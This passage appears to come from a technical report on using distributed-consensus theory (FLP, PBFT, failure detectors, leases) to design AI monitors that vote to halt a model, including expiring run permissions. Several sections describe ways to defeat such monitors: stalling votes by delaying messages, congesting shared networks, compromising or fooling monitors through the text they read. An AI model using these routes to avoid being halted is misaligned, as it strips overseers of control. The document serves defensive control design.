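In a citation published by the distributed computing conference DISC (2007), the Dijkstra Prize committee credited the winning paper by Dwork and colleagues with helping people understand this division between safety at all times and progress in stable periods. The endless run in the FLP theorem is still possible, but only on a network that never stays stable for long enough.

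Dwork and colleagues also calculate the bound. In their protocols for crashes and for Byzantine faults with signatures, every working process decides within 4(n + 1) rounds after the network settles. Each leader has four rounds, and a working leader gets a turn within one full rotation. With four monitors, the limit is 20 rounds. If each round took one second, the 20 seconds would fit within OpenAI's 35, but the count starts when the network settles, not when a monitor detects a problem.

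PBFT's time-outs can add a further delay. Suppose the network recovers when the next node in line to lead has crashed. Miller and colleagues calculate that the other nodes may then have to wait about twice as long as the outage before they replace it, because their time-outs grew during the outage. After a ten-minute outage, the monitors could wait another twenty minutes. A designer can cap the time-out, but then the protocol may never reach a decision if the network is consistently slower than the cap allows.

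### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg separated the question of timing from the rest of the protocol. They gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, may change at any time and may differ from one process to another. Two kinds of property describe how good a detector is:

- **Completeness** concerns crashes that the detector misses. For example, every working monitor may have to suspect every crashed monitor permanently from some moment on.
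- **Accuracy** concerns false suspicions. For example, from some moment on, there may have to be at least one working monitor that no working monitor suspects.

Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, identified the least information about crashes that monitors need to reach consensus when a majority of them keep working. A failure detector provides this information if it has the accuracy property above and a weaker form of completeness, which requires only that at least one working monitor permanently susp  each crashed monitor. They proved that monitors can use any detector sufficient for consensus to build one with these two properties. If half or more of the monitors may crash, consensus needs a strictly stronger detector.

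These requirements allow many mistakes. With five monitors, the detectors could suspect three working ones throughout the run and repeatedly suspect and clear a fourth, as long as they all eventually stop suspecting the fifth. No monitor needs to know which one is no longer suspected or when the suspicions stopped. As with partial synchrony, the good period only has to last until the monitors decide.

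In the FLP proof, the other monitors cannot wait for B's decisive step, because B may have crashed. *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (Lynch and Sastry, 2015) shows that with a strong enough failure detector, the decisive step always belongs to a process that never crashes, so the others can wait for it.

A detector of this quality cannot exist in a fully asynchronous system, because it would make consensus possible there. *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, explains that real detectors are built mainly on time-outs. They often add heartbeats, regular messages that show a process is still running. These detectors still depend on an assumption about time, but an engineer can examine and improve it in one component.

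### Why false suspicions don't cause disagreement

In Chandra and Toueg's protocol, each round has a leader chosen in advance. Every monitor sends the leader its current preference and the round in which it adopted that preference. The leader waits for a majority of these reports, picks the most recently adopted preference and proposes it. Each monitor then waits for the proposal. If the proposal arrives, the monitor adopts and acknowledges it. If the monitor suspects the leader first, it sends a refusal. The leader waits for replies from a majority. If they are all acknowledgments, the leader decides on the proposed preference. Otherwise, everyone moves on to the next leader.

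The protocol uses the detector only while a monitor waits for the leader's proposal. A false suspicion makes the monitor give up on that leader, but it never lets the monitor decide alone. Suppose A leads with "halt", B acknowledges, and A decides. C wrongly suspects A and moves to the next round as leader, with "continue" as its current value. C needs reports from two monitors, so at least one comes from A or B. Both adopted "halt" more recently than C adopted "continue", so C proposes "halt".

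Skeen's three-phase commit lacks this protection, so a false crash report can cause a contradiction. Castro and Liskov warn of a related danger in Rampart and SecureRing, two Byzantine systems that preceded theirs and relied on timing for correctness as well as progress. An attacker could delay messages to or from honest nodes until the system classed them as faulty and expelled them. Delaying messages is usually easier than taking over nodes. If A were compromised and B and C were expelled, for example, A would make up half of the remaining group.

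Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors are designed for crashes. A compromised monitor can send every heartbeat on time and still refuse to do its job. PBFT's timers avoid this problem by checking whether the group has completed the request, even if the leader appears to be running. The same check helps when an honest monitor's language model has stopped responding but the surrounding program still sends heartbeats.

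### Delays in AI monitors

The time a language model needs to reach a verdict varies with the length of the evidence and of its own reasoning. This variation matters because consensus that tolerates even one crash requires a limit on processing speed as well as on message delay. Dwork and colleagues found that consensus requires the same number of monitors when processing and communication are both partially synchronous as when only communication is.

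If the network is reliably fast and only the monitors' speed is uncertain, the requirements are lower. The protocol tolerates any number of crashes, and with signed messages, 2f + 1 monitors are enough to tolerate f Byzantine faults, so tolerating one compromised monitor takes three monitors instead of four. However, when a monitor is faulty, the protocol guarantees that the decision follows a unanimous vote only if a trusted party has signed the starting verdicts.

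A better solution is to make the protocol's timing independent of the language model. The program around the model can answer protocol messages immediately and report "no verdict yet" while the model is still reading. The timing assumption then applies to a small program whose speed is much easier to predict, and a monitor whose model is slow no longer looks crashed. The designer must still decide how to count a missing verdict.

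Overload is harder to handle because it can slow every monitor at once. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg name unpredictable load as the practical source of asynchrony. If the monitors share a pool of chips with the model they watch, a surge in the model's use slows all of them, and the surge may coincide with the incident they need to judge. Three slow monitors out of four can prevent a decision even though none has failed. Their time-outs then trigger changes of leader, which add messages to a system that is already behind.

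Castro and Liskov assume that nodes fail independently. To make this more likely under attack, they recommend that each node have different software, a different operating system, and a different password and administrator. These precautions don't help if the monitors all depend on the same overloaded network. The watched model may also use that network, and even a model that does not resist being stopped can congest it, for example by copying large files or starting thousands of agents.

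### Stalling a protocol by delaying messages

Deliberate delays are worse than ordinary congestion. In Miller and colleagues' test, a hostile scheduler stalled PBFT just by delaying messages, without breaking into any node.

This does not contradict PBFT's guarantee, which assumes that delays don't keep growing faster than the time-outs. To keep the protocol stalled, the attacker has to impose longer and longer delays. Castro and Liskov considered that unlikely in a real system whose faults somebody eventually repairs. This may be reassuring for a database, but an attacker trying to keep monitors from halting a dangerous model may need to stall them for only an hour.

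Smaller delays can slow a protocol without stopping it. In *Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols*, Bhujel, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed the leader's messages by a quarter of a second in a group of 31 nodes. At the highest load they tested, HotStuff, a later protocol similar to PBFT, took a median of 6.3 seconds to confirm a transaction. Their own system, which can switch to a protocol without a leader, took 3.9 seconds.

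No time-out avoids the problem completely. If the time-out is too short, the monitors replace working leaders before they can finish, as happened to B and C above. If it is too long, a crashed leader delays the decision. Miller and colleagues argue that every protocol that uses time-outs to cope with crashes faces this tradeoff.

### Separate networks and reserved capacity

A company could reply that its monitors can have their own network connections and chips, with enough capacity for the busiest day. Neither the watched model's traffic nor a surge of users would then slow the monitors' verdicts or delay their votes.

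This reply has good support. Miller and colleagues designed HoneyBadgerBFT for large groups of participants who are spread across the internet and don't trust one another. They contrast this with Google's lock service Chubby, which typically has five nodes under one operator and tolerates two crashes. Their project page describes protocols with built-in time-outs as best suited to well-controlled settings such as corporate data centres. A few monitors that one company runs for its own model are much closer to Chubby's setting than to a cryptocurrency's.

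But isolating the monitors makes them less independent. Monitors in one building, on one private network and under one team of administrators have predictable delays, but a single power cut or stolen password can affect them all. Spreading them among several companies and cities makes a common failure less likely but requires longer connections with less predictable delays. A compromised monitor could also flood the private network from inside unless each connection has its own traffic limit.

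The logs the monitors read and the orders they send to the switches must still pass between the monitors' own network and the watched system. Delays there postpone the evidence and the halt, though they don't endanger agreement among the monitors. A fast decision is of little use if the order reaches Singapore an hour later.

The timing assumption therefore seems reasonable on a well-run private network for a decision that can wait, such as permission to delete a database. If the assumption fails, the agent waits longer. If it fails during an emergency halt, the model keeps running, and the most likely causes of failure, overload and attack, are also likely to accompany an emergency. A one-way halt needs no leader and no agreement on timing, so there is little reason to make it depend on either.

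### Time-outs with coins as a back-up

Hybrid protocols use time-outs when messages arrive on time and coin flips when they don't. Aguilera and Toueg combined Ben-Or's protocol with a failure detector. After Ben-Or's report and proposal steps, each monitor sends its result to the round's leader. The leader sends everyone a value it has received or, if all the results are "?", the outcome of a single coin flip. A monitor that suspects the leader has failed stops waiting and keeps its own value, or flips its own coin if it has none.

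The protocol lets the monitors reach a decision as long as either its failure detector or its coins work. If the detector eventually becomes accurate enough, the monitors are certain to decide, even if an attacker controls every coin. If the coins are fair, the monitors decide with probability 1, even if every detector always suspects every monitor. In either case, the detectors must eventually suspect crashed monitors permanently, which time-outs can easily ensure. Agreement holds even if both the coins and the detector fail.

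An optimised version takes only two rounds of messages if the first leader works and no process wrongly suspects it. Aguilera and Toueg expect most runs to be like this, since bad periods are usually rare and short. The protocol handles crashes but not compromised monitors.

Bhujel and colleagues review hybrid protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults. Some start with a fast leader-based protocol and switch to a randomised one when a preset trigger fires, but engineers have to tune the trigger carefully. Others run both protocols at once, which wastes work if bad conditions are rare. For a few monitors that vote only occasionally, the waste would probably be small. The two protocols must still be designed as one system so that they cannot reach different decisions on the same question.

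Bhujel and colleagues' system, BFTide, instead measures network conditions and lets the nodes vote to change protocols. It attaches these votes to ordinary messages, and 2f + 1 matching votes fix the point at which the new protocol takes over. This adds 10 to 21 percent to the median delay when no switch is necessary. But the old protocol must keep working until it reaches that point, so BFTide cannot guarantee a switch away from a protocol that has already stalled. It also needs several measurement periods before it switches, so it suits a steady stream of transactions better than a single urgent vote.

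A hybrid that already includes the randomised path is therefore a better choice for monitors that need consensus during an attack, because an attacker cannot stall the vote merely by slowing each leader in turn. But randomisation still cannot guarantee a decision by a deadline, so stopping the model during a network outage requires a switch that can act using its own clock.

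## Permission to run that expires unless renewed

A switch with its own clock can stop the model without receiving any message. Each approval to run lasts for a fixed time, L, and the switch stops the model when that time is up unless the monitors have sent a new approval. Under a one-way halt, by contrast, the model keeps running if the monitors send nothing.

### How a switch renews its approval

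1. The switch notes the time on its own clock and sends every monitor a request containing a new random number.
2. A monitor that is willing to let the model run signs the request and returns it. A monitor that is unwilling sends nothing.
3. Once the switch has signatures on the same request from q different monitors, its approval lasts until L after the time it noted in step 1.
4. If that moment passes without a newer approval, the switch stops the model.

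The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the same safeguard for AI chips that work only with a current licence. Those chips also start with no allowance when they power on. A switch should likewise start without an approval, because after a restart it may not know how old its last approval is.

The number of signatures needed to renew permission, q, must be at least f + 1 and at most n − f, the same limits as for k, the number of votes needed to halt. With three monitors, one of them possibly compromised, q must be 2. Withholding a signature works like a vote to halt, and the model stops if n − q + 1 monitors do so. In this example that is two of the three, as in the basic rule.

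The switch has to count an approval's duration, L, from the time of the request, not from the arrival of the reply. Suppose L is one minute, and A and B sign a request at noon, but the network delays their replies. At 12:02 both detect a danger and stop signing. If the switch counted from the reply, signatures that arrived at 12:30 would let the model run until 12:31. Counted from the request, the approval expired at 12:01, so the switch ignores the late signatures.

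### Which FLP premise this drops

The switch needs a clock whose error has a known limit, and it must act promptly when that clock shows the approval has expired. A private clock that could run at any speed would not be enough, because it might take a day to count sixty seconds. The design therefore drops the FLP premise that processes have no usable clocks. For the switch alone, it also drops the premise that a process may be arbitrarily slow. It still allows messages to take any length of time.

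Good clocks alone would not make consensus possible, because with no limit on message delay, a monitor that has crashed can't be told apart from one that is slow. The switch avoids this problem by stopping the model in either case. As in a one-way halt, "continue" is never a final decision, so one site can run while another is off.

Expiry also changes which guarantee depends on the network. Under a one-way halt, slow messages can postpone the stop for any length of time. With expiry, the set limit on how long the model can run past its last approved request is a safety property. Slow messages cannot violate it, but they can stop a harmless model.

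### Leases on cached files

Computer scientists call a time-limited right of this kind a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, perhaps for ten seconds, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change, without having to find out whether the workstation crashed or the network failed.

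Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later Andrew file system, which in effect gave out leases that never expired. Its server notified workstations when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it made the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old copy. Andrew's workstations limited the problem by checking with the server every ten minutes. Similarly, if a halt order never reaches Singapore, the model may keep running there, and a plain one-way halt has no periodic check to limit how long.

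In Gray and Cheriton's main calculation, the term starts when the server grants the lease, so the workstation must subtract the time the lease spent in transit and an allowance for differences between the clocks. A switch that counts the term from its own request doesn't need to estimate the transit time. Gray and Cheriton note that leases need only a known limit on how fast clocks drift. A slow clock in a workstation or a switch is dangerous because it can let either one keep using an expired lease, whereas a fast clock only causes extra renewals.

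Short leases need more messages. If a thousand switches each contact three monitors every 20 seconds, each monitor receives 50 requests a second. A small program can sign 50 renewals a second, but a language model could not reread its evidence for each one. The program can rely on the language model's latest verdict and refuse to sign once that verdict is, say, 30 seconds old. The monitored model may then run up to 30 seconds longer on outdated evidence. Without an age limit, the program might keep signing after its language model had crashed, so the crash would no longer count against renewal.

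### How long the model can keep running

Suppose L is 60 seconds, the switch's clock runs at most 1 percent slow, and the model takes up to 5 seconds to stop. The clock takes at most 60/0.99, or about 60.6, seconds to count 60 seconds. The model therefore stops at most about 65.6 seconds after the request that led to its last approval.

The same limit applies from the moment A and B have both stopped signing. Any approval needs a signature from at least one of them, and a monitor signs only after the switch has made its request, so the last approved request must have come before that moment. To stop within OpenAI's 35 seconds under the same assumptions, L could be at most 29.7 seconds.

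Suppose the switch makes one request a minute, shortly before its approval expires, and each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the switch stops a harmless model about once a week.

Asking every 20 seconds makes false stops much rarer. After a successful request, the switch can try again at 20 and 40 seconds before the approval expires at 60. If failures are independent, the chance that both attempts fail is one in 100 million, which means about one false stop in 60 years.

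But real failures often happen together. Any outage longer than 40 seconds makes both requests fail, so the true rate of false stops depends mostly on how often the network or the monitors fail for that long. A longer L prevents some of these false stops, but it also lets a dangerous model run longer.

### A stop order that nobody can confirm

A and B send a stop order to Singapore and hear nothing back. Either the network lost the order and the model is still running, or the model stopped and the network lost the reply. They can't tell which happened unless a reply gets through, however often they repeat the order. Feldgoise and colleagues note that anyone issuing such an order may have to work out how to verify the shutdown.

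This is part of the two generals problem, also known as the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win only if they attack together, and neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

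General A proposes an attack at dawn, and B sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether it arrived, so A has to acknowledge it in turn, and so on. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough to coordinate the attack, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost. One message fewer would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number can't be zero, because B would then not know about the plan.

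Halpern and Moses add that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. The one-way halt can guarantee that if one site halts, the others eventually will, but only under the assumption that the network eventually delivers every message.

The impossibility proof also assumes that neither general attacks if no messages arrive. Expiring permission reverses that default, since a site that receives nothing stops. Both sites can therefore stop without communicating, but keeping them both running becomes difficult. Dublin may receive its renewal while Singapore does not. If messages could be lost, the only way to guarantee that the sites were always both running or both off would be never to renew. Expiry is thus unsuitable for tasks where a mismatch between sites does damage.

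An operator can confirm a halt by waiting instead of receiving a reply. Once A and B have each given the operator a signed statement that they have stopped renewing, no further request can collect two signatures. If Singapore's switch works, the model there is off within 65.6 seconds. An operator whose clock may run 1 percent fast should wait until that clock has counted 66.3 seconds. Gray and Cheriton similarly point out that a system with reliable clocks can draw conclusions after a period without communication.

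### Copies that no order can reach

Petrie argues for expiring licences because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and kept it offline. The proposed chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each checking for its own licence and controlling some essential operation. A thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of a current AI chip.

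These licences limit the amount of computing rather than the running time. Each authorised operation uses up part of an allowance, and the circuit blocks its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. The limit doesn't depend on a clock, but a chip that works slowly can make its allowance last a long time. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), measures use in clock cycles and suggests comparing a chip's several hardware clocks to detect tampering. It also suggests storing several licences on the chip to avoid needless interruptions, though each spare licence lets the chip run longer after the authority stops issuing new ones.

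*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licensing as a pause button that governments could use to halt large AI projects. But the licences would last too long for an emergency halt. Petrie recommends a validity period such as several days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection. Even a one-day licence could leave a dangerous model running for up to a day.

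A company can instead combine halt votes with a shorter approval. Votes stop every site they can reach, often within seconds, and expiry stops the others. The company can then choose a somewhat longer L than it could with expiry alone, and have fewer false stops. The switch should also record why it stopped the model, because fresh approvals can safely restart it after an outage, but only a human operator should restart it after a halt vote.

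OpenAI has adopted a narrower rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that when the company's monitoring system flags a process, the process halts unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time. A flagged process therefore halts if staff don't respond, but if the monitors crash before raising an alert, the 30 minutes never start and the model keeps running.

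### Why the sites stop at different moments

Even if every message arrives, two sites cannot guarantee that they will stop at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses show why with an example in which a message arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay. Suppose the delay is one second, and Dublin sends Singapore a stop order at noon without a timestamp.

Dublin can't be sure that Singapore has the order until 12:00:01. Singapore doesn't know whether the order took a second to arrive, so it must wait one second after receiving the order to be sure that Dublin is sure. Dublin must allow for the slower case, so it can't be sure that Singapore has reached this point until 12:00:02. Each further level of "Dublin knows that Singapore knows" takes another second, and a guaranteed simultaneous stop needs infinitely many levels.

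The problem disappears if the delay is known exactly or the sites share a perfect clock. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, by Moses and Tuttle, gives protocols for simultaneous action in synchronous systems. But Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems always have some uncertainty about when processes start and when messages arrive. Such systems can only guarantee that the sites act within a known interval, which is enough for most purposes.

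With L = 60 seconds, the interval can be as long as 65.6 seconds, because Dublin's approval might end just after the monitors stop signing, when Singapore has only just renewed. The monitors could shorten the interval by giving every approval the same end time, such as 12:05:00. If the sites' clocks differed by at most a tenth of a second and stopping took up to 5 seconds, the sites would stop within 5.1 seconds of each other. But a shared end time requires synchronised clocks, not just clocks with a limited rate of error.

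### Reactor protection and flight computers

Nuclear reactors have long used systems that shut them down when a signal is lost. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one with four channels, each with its own sensors. The reactor shuts down when the same quantity reaches its limit in any two channels. Low pressure in one channel and a different problem in another don't trigger a shutdown.

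Electric current keeps the relays in each channel closed. A channel without power therefore looks the same as one that has detected a problem, and a complete loss of power trips the reactor. The reactor runs only while at least three of the four channels keep renewing permission, so q = 3. A sensor can also fail by showing a normal reading, in which case the other channels must detect the danger.

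According to the manual, three channels are too few. A two-out-of-three rule tolerates one faulty sensor, whether it reports a false danger or misses a real one. But technicians have to trip a channel to test it, and then either of the other two can cause a needless shutdown on its own. With four channels, they can bypass the one being tested and still apply a two-out-of-three rule to the rest.

The channels in this system vote through relay circuits, without exchanging messages or synchronising clocks. The design assumes only that the sensors and relays respond quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a different design in which a failed sensor likewise counts as having detected a problem, and the reactor shuts down within seconds of the trip signal.

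An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state, so its computers must keep issuing commands after a fault. SIFT, an experimental flight-control computer that SRI International designed for NASA in the 1970s, ran each critical task on at least three processors and used the majority result. John Wensley, Leslie Lamport and colleagues explained in 1978 that the processors needed only loosely synchronised clocks. Each processor used its clock to determine when the others' results were due, so it didn't have to wait indefinitely for a processor that sent nothing.

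| System | Voting rule | Timing assumption | Effect of one silent voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection (NRC manual) | two of four channels trip the reactor | sensors and relays respond quickly | counts towards a shutdown |
| SIFT flight computer | majority of at least three results | loosely synchronised clocks and timely messages | the others outvote it and the aircraft flies on |
| Expiring permission | q of n monitors keep the model running | limited error in the switch's clock | counts towards a stop |

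### Outages that stop every copy

If each of three monitors is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two are unavailable about 0.03 percent of the time, or 2.6 hours a year. During those hours the switches cannot renew permission to run, so every copy of the model stops.

Assuming that backups fail independently can be misleading. According to an NRC account, a sudden fall and rise in voltage disabled two of the four backup supplies at one nuclear plant. The other two had the same weakness and survived only by luck.

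Signing keys are another shared weakness. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, licensed chips would stop permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. A thief with the keys could instead issue unlimited licences. Requiring several independent parties to sign, as the monitors do here, makes theft harder, but if too many keys were lost, the switches would not receive enough signatures.

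Expiry also lets an attacker shut down a useful model by blocking messages for about a minute, whereas blocking the messages for a one-way halt keeps a dangerous model running. A rival or an extortionist might prefer the shutdown, so the renewal service needs protection even when the model is harmless.

### A compromised monitor that withholds renewal

With three monitors and q = 2, a compromised C cannot stop the model while A and B keep signing, but if B is offline for maintenance, C can stop it by refusing to sign.

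Adding a fourth monitor solves only part of the problem. With q = 2, C can no longer stop the model during maintenance, but if the watched model fools B, the signatures of B and C keep it running even though A and D refuse to sign. With q = 3, A and D can stop it, but so can C whenever another monitor is offline. Five monitors with q = 3 handle both cases. Halt votes need the same numbers to allow for one compromised monitor, one fooled monitor and one false alarm.

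### When stopping does harm

Shutting down a reactor also has drawbacks. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), identified the feedwater control system as a cause of 27 reactor trips over about five years. Its proposals include redundant controls and, for some events, a rapid but controlled reduction in power instead of a trip.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that shutting down a widely used AI model could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for a shutdown. The harm depends on the service. A writing assistant can be off for ten minutes with little damage, but a model that helps dispatch ambulances may not be safe to stop without a replacement.

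Whether expiry is worth using depends on how often it prevents a disaster and how often it causes a false stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it stops one dangerous, unreachable copy every ten years. If it also causes one false stop a week, it is worth using only if that copy would have done more than about 520 times the harm of a false stop. With one false stop a year, the threshold falls to ten times. Reducing false stops through more frequent requests and independent monitors may therefore matter as much as the choice of L.

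Expiry can restrict a model instead of shutting it down completely. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose licence has expired can keep running at reduced capacity. A switch could similarly block new tasks and risky actions, or transfer urgent work to a simpler system. The reduced mode has to limit what the model can do, because a slower model may still be able to do serious damage. For an ambulance service, the simpler system also has to work without the monitors, because the outage that stops the model may have disabled them.

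## Language models as voters

The theorems describe a process as a program that follows fixed rules until it fails. A monitor built on a language model may take minutes to reach a verdict, misread a message or give different answers to the same question, so it isn't obvious that the theorems apply to it.

In a 2026 blog post, *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a verification researcher (someone who works on proving programs correct) argues that the FLP theorem and the limits on Byzantine faults apply to groups of language-model agents no matter how capable the models become.

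### Why better models might not help

The post responds to people who expect the next generation of models to coordinate without special tools. The argument runs as follows:

- A request such as "an app to track recipes" fits many different programs. Agents that build parts of the app at the same time must settle on one of them, which is a consensus problem.
- An agent may leave a message unread for any length of time while it reasons or runs a tool, so delays have no bound.
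- An agent can crash, for instance by starting a tool that never finishes.
- By the FLP theorem, the agents therefore cannot guarantee both a correct program and an eventual agreement.
- An agent that misreads the request acts like a Byzantine process, so consensus is impossible if a third or more of the agents misread it.

The post is right that the theorem holds however intelligent the agents are. The FLP proof puts no limit on what a process can compute or remember, so smarter agents can still run forever without reaching a decision.

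The post understates the theorem by saying it rules out consensus "in bounded time". Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that a deterministic protocol cannot guarantee a decision even with unlimited time. The post's wording doesn't distinguish consensus from a one-way halt, which also has no time limit when messages can take any length of time, but always happens eventually if enough monitors vote for it.

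### Slow answers and crashes

Language models vary greatly in speed. Ruan, Wang and colleagues timed three models on competition mathematics problems in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025). The slowest model took 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest took 5.8. On easier problems, each of the three was sometimes the slowest, so a designer could not just leave out one slow model.

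These delays are long, but the program that calls the model can limit them by capping the length of its answer and by no longer waiting after, say, two minutes. Ruan and colleagues count a model that reasons forever as crashed and assume partial synchrony for the network, which makes consensus possible. The post also accepts that partial synchrony and failure detectors offer ways round the theorem. It suggests letting agents check which other agents' processes are still running, but concedes that a running process may be stuck in a tool call. A time limit on the verdict would catch this.

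A time limit can also discard a correct verdict from a slow monitor. This loss is avoidable in a one-way halt, because the switch can count a halt vote whenever it arrives.

### Misreadings and ambiguous messages

Treating a misreading as a Byzantine fault is safe but often too pessimistic, because an agent that has misread a request will usually tell everyone the same thing. The same is true of a monitor that the watched model has fooled. Suppose one of three agents misreads the request, and each sends its interpretation to the other two. If the messages arrive on time, all three hold the same list of interpretations and can reach agreement by applying the same rule to it. Tolerating a Byzantine fault would generally take four agents. If two of the three misread the request, all three still agree, though possibly on the wrong interpretation.

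The post also misprints the Byzantine bound n > 3f as n > 3f + 1, which would require five processes to tolerate one fault.

Ordinary language can cause a problem closer to a real Byzantine fault. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that messages between agents have no formal types and can drift in meaning over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. Suppose A writes "I lean towards halting" to both B and C. B counts this as a vote to halt, but C does not. A was honest, yet the effect is the same as if it had sent them contradictory votes. A fixed format with one permitted word for each verdict prevents this.

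Another objection is that language models are not deterministic. Meiklejohn lists this among the reasons agents don't map exactly onto the nodes of a distributed system. But as with the coin flips in Ben-Or's protocol, randomness in a model's verdict doesn't make the protocol itself random, so the FLP theorem still applies.

### Writing software and voting to halt

The argument is weakest when applied to halting, because halt votes don't conflict the way software designs can. Two agents building an app may choose incompatible designs, and accepting one means discarding work on the other. The post describes agents that keep reversing each other's decisions. Halt votes can arrive in any order, and no monitor can reverse another's vote.

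In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave twenty programming tasks to teams of up to five agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When agents chose their own tasks, they edited the same files at once, overwrote one another's work and started tasks before their prerequisites were finished. The median self-organised team had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. These teams were typically slower than a single agent.

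Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed and conflicts, and they leave tolerance of faulty agents to future work. Monitors that vote separately are more like their teams with assigned tasks, since each monitor has its own job and doesn't need to negotiate.

### Experiments on agreement by conversation

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked language models to reach agreement by talking. They gave each agent a number from 0 to 50 and told the group to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

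In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a similar game with a fixed number of rounds and a smaller model. Their malicious agents tried to pull the others towards opposite ends of the range.

| Experiment | Honest agents | Malicious agents | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B | none | 15.8% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-14B | none | 67.4% |
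| Anand and Pappas | 15 copies of Llama-3.2-3B | none | 70% |
| Anand and Pappas | 15 copies of Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 10% |
| Anand and Pappas | 15 copies of Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 30% |

Anand and Pappas ran only ten trials for each figure, which may explain why four malicious agents appear to do less damage than two. Berdoz and colleagues did 600 runs without malicious agents, in which success fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that others might be malicious lowered their success from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, even though all of them were honest. Adding one to four malicious agents to a group of eight reduced success further.

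These groups usually failed by running out of rounds, and seldom by stopping on an invalid result. In the game by Anand and Pappas, too, a group failed when its honest members still held different numbers at the end.

Larger groups can do even worse. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents built on open-source models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6 percent). People in similar experiments succeeded between 18 and 95 percent of the time, depending on conditions. *DPBench* (2026) tested five leading models on a different task, in which five agents reach for shared resources at the same moment without communicating. The agents deadlocked, each waiting for another, in 25 percent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

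However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got perfect scores on the consensus task in *AgentsNet* (2025), while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.67 out of 1. The results with small models therefore probably understate what the best current models can do.

The failures and successes in the two number games are not evidence for or against the FLP theorem, because the games did not meet its premises. Every message arrived by the end of its round, and no agent crashed. Under these conditions, honest agents can agree in one round if they all send their numbers and adopt the smallest. The groups failed because nothing made the models follow such a rule.

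A group can also agree on a wrong answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents working together. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because others had, without checking the answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small models confidently agreed on false claims. Monitors that confer before voting could likewise persuade one another to drop a correct alarm.

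### Leaving only the verdict to the model

Anand and Pappas also tried using ordinary code to filter the other agents' numbers before each model saw them. The code removed the highest and lowest numbers, as many from each end as there were malicious agents. With this filter, every group with two or four malicious agents reached agreement. In a separate test without malicious agents, removing six numbers from each end raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent. The malicious agents' numbers were easy to filter out because they were extreme, and a subtler attacker might evade the filter.

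For a halt, a designer can keep the model out of the protocol altogether:

1. An ordinary program gives the model the evidence and asks for a one-word verdict.
2. If the answer is "halt", the program signs a halt vote and sends it to every switch. The model cannot withdraw the vote.
3. If the answer is "continue", has the wrong format or never comes, the program sends no halt vote. It can ask again when there is new evidence.
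4. The program also handles all signatures, timers and repeated messages.

This program is now the process that the theorems describe, and the model only supplies its input. The program is deterministic and small enough for engineers to prove correct. If the monitors' task is consensus, the FLP theorem applies to their programs as it would to any others.

This separation also limits the damage if the watched model manipulates a monitor through the text the monitor reads. The monitor's model may still wrongly decide to halt or to continue, but it cannot vote twice or send "halt" to Dublin and "continue" to Singapore. This protection holds only if the model cannot reach the program or its signing key.

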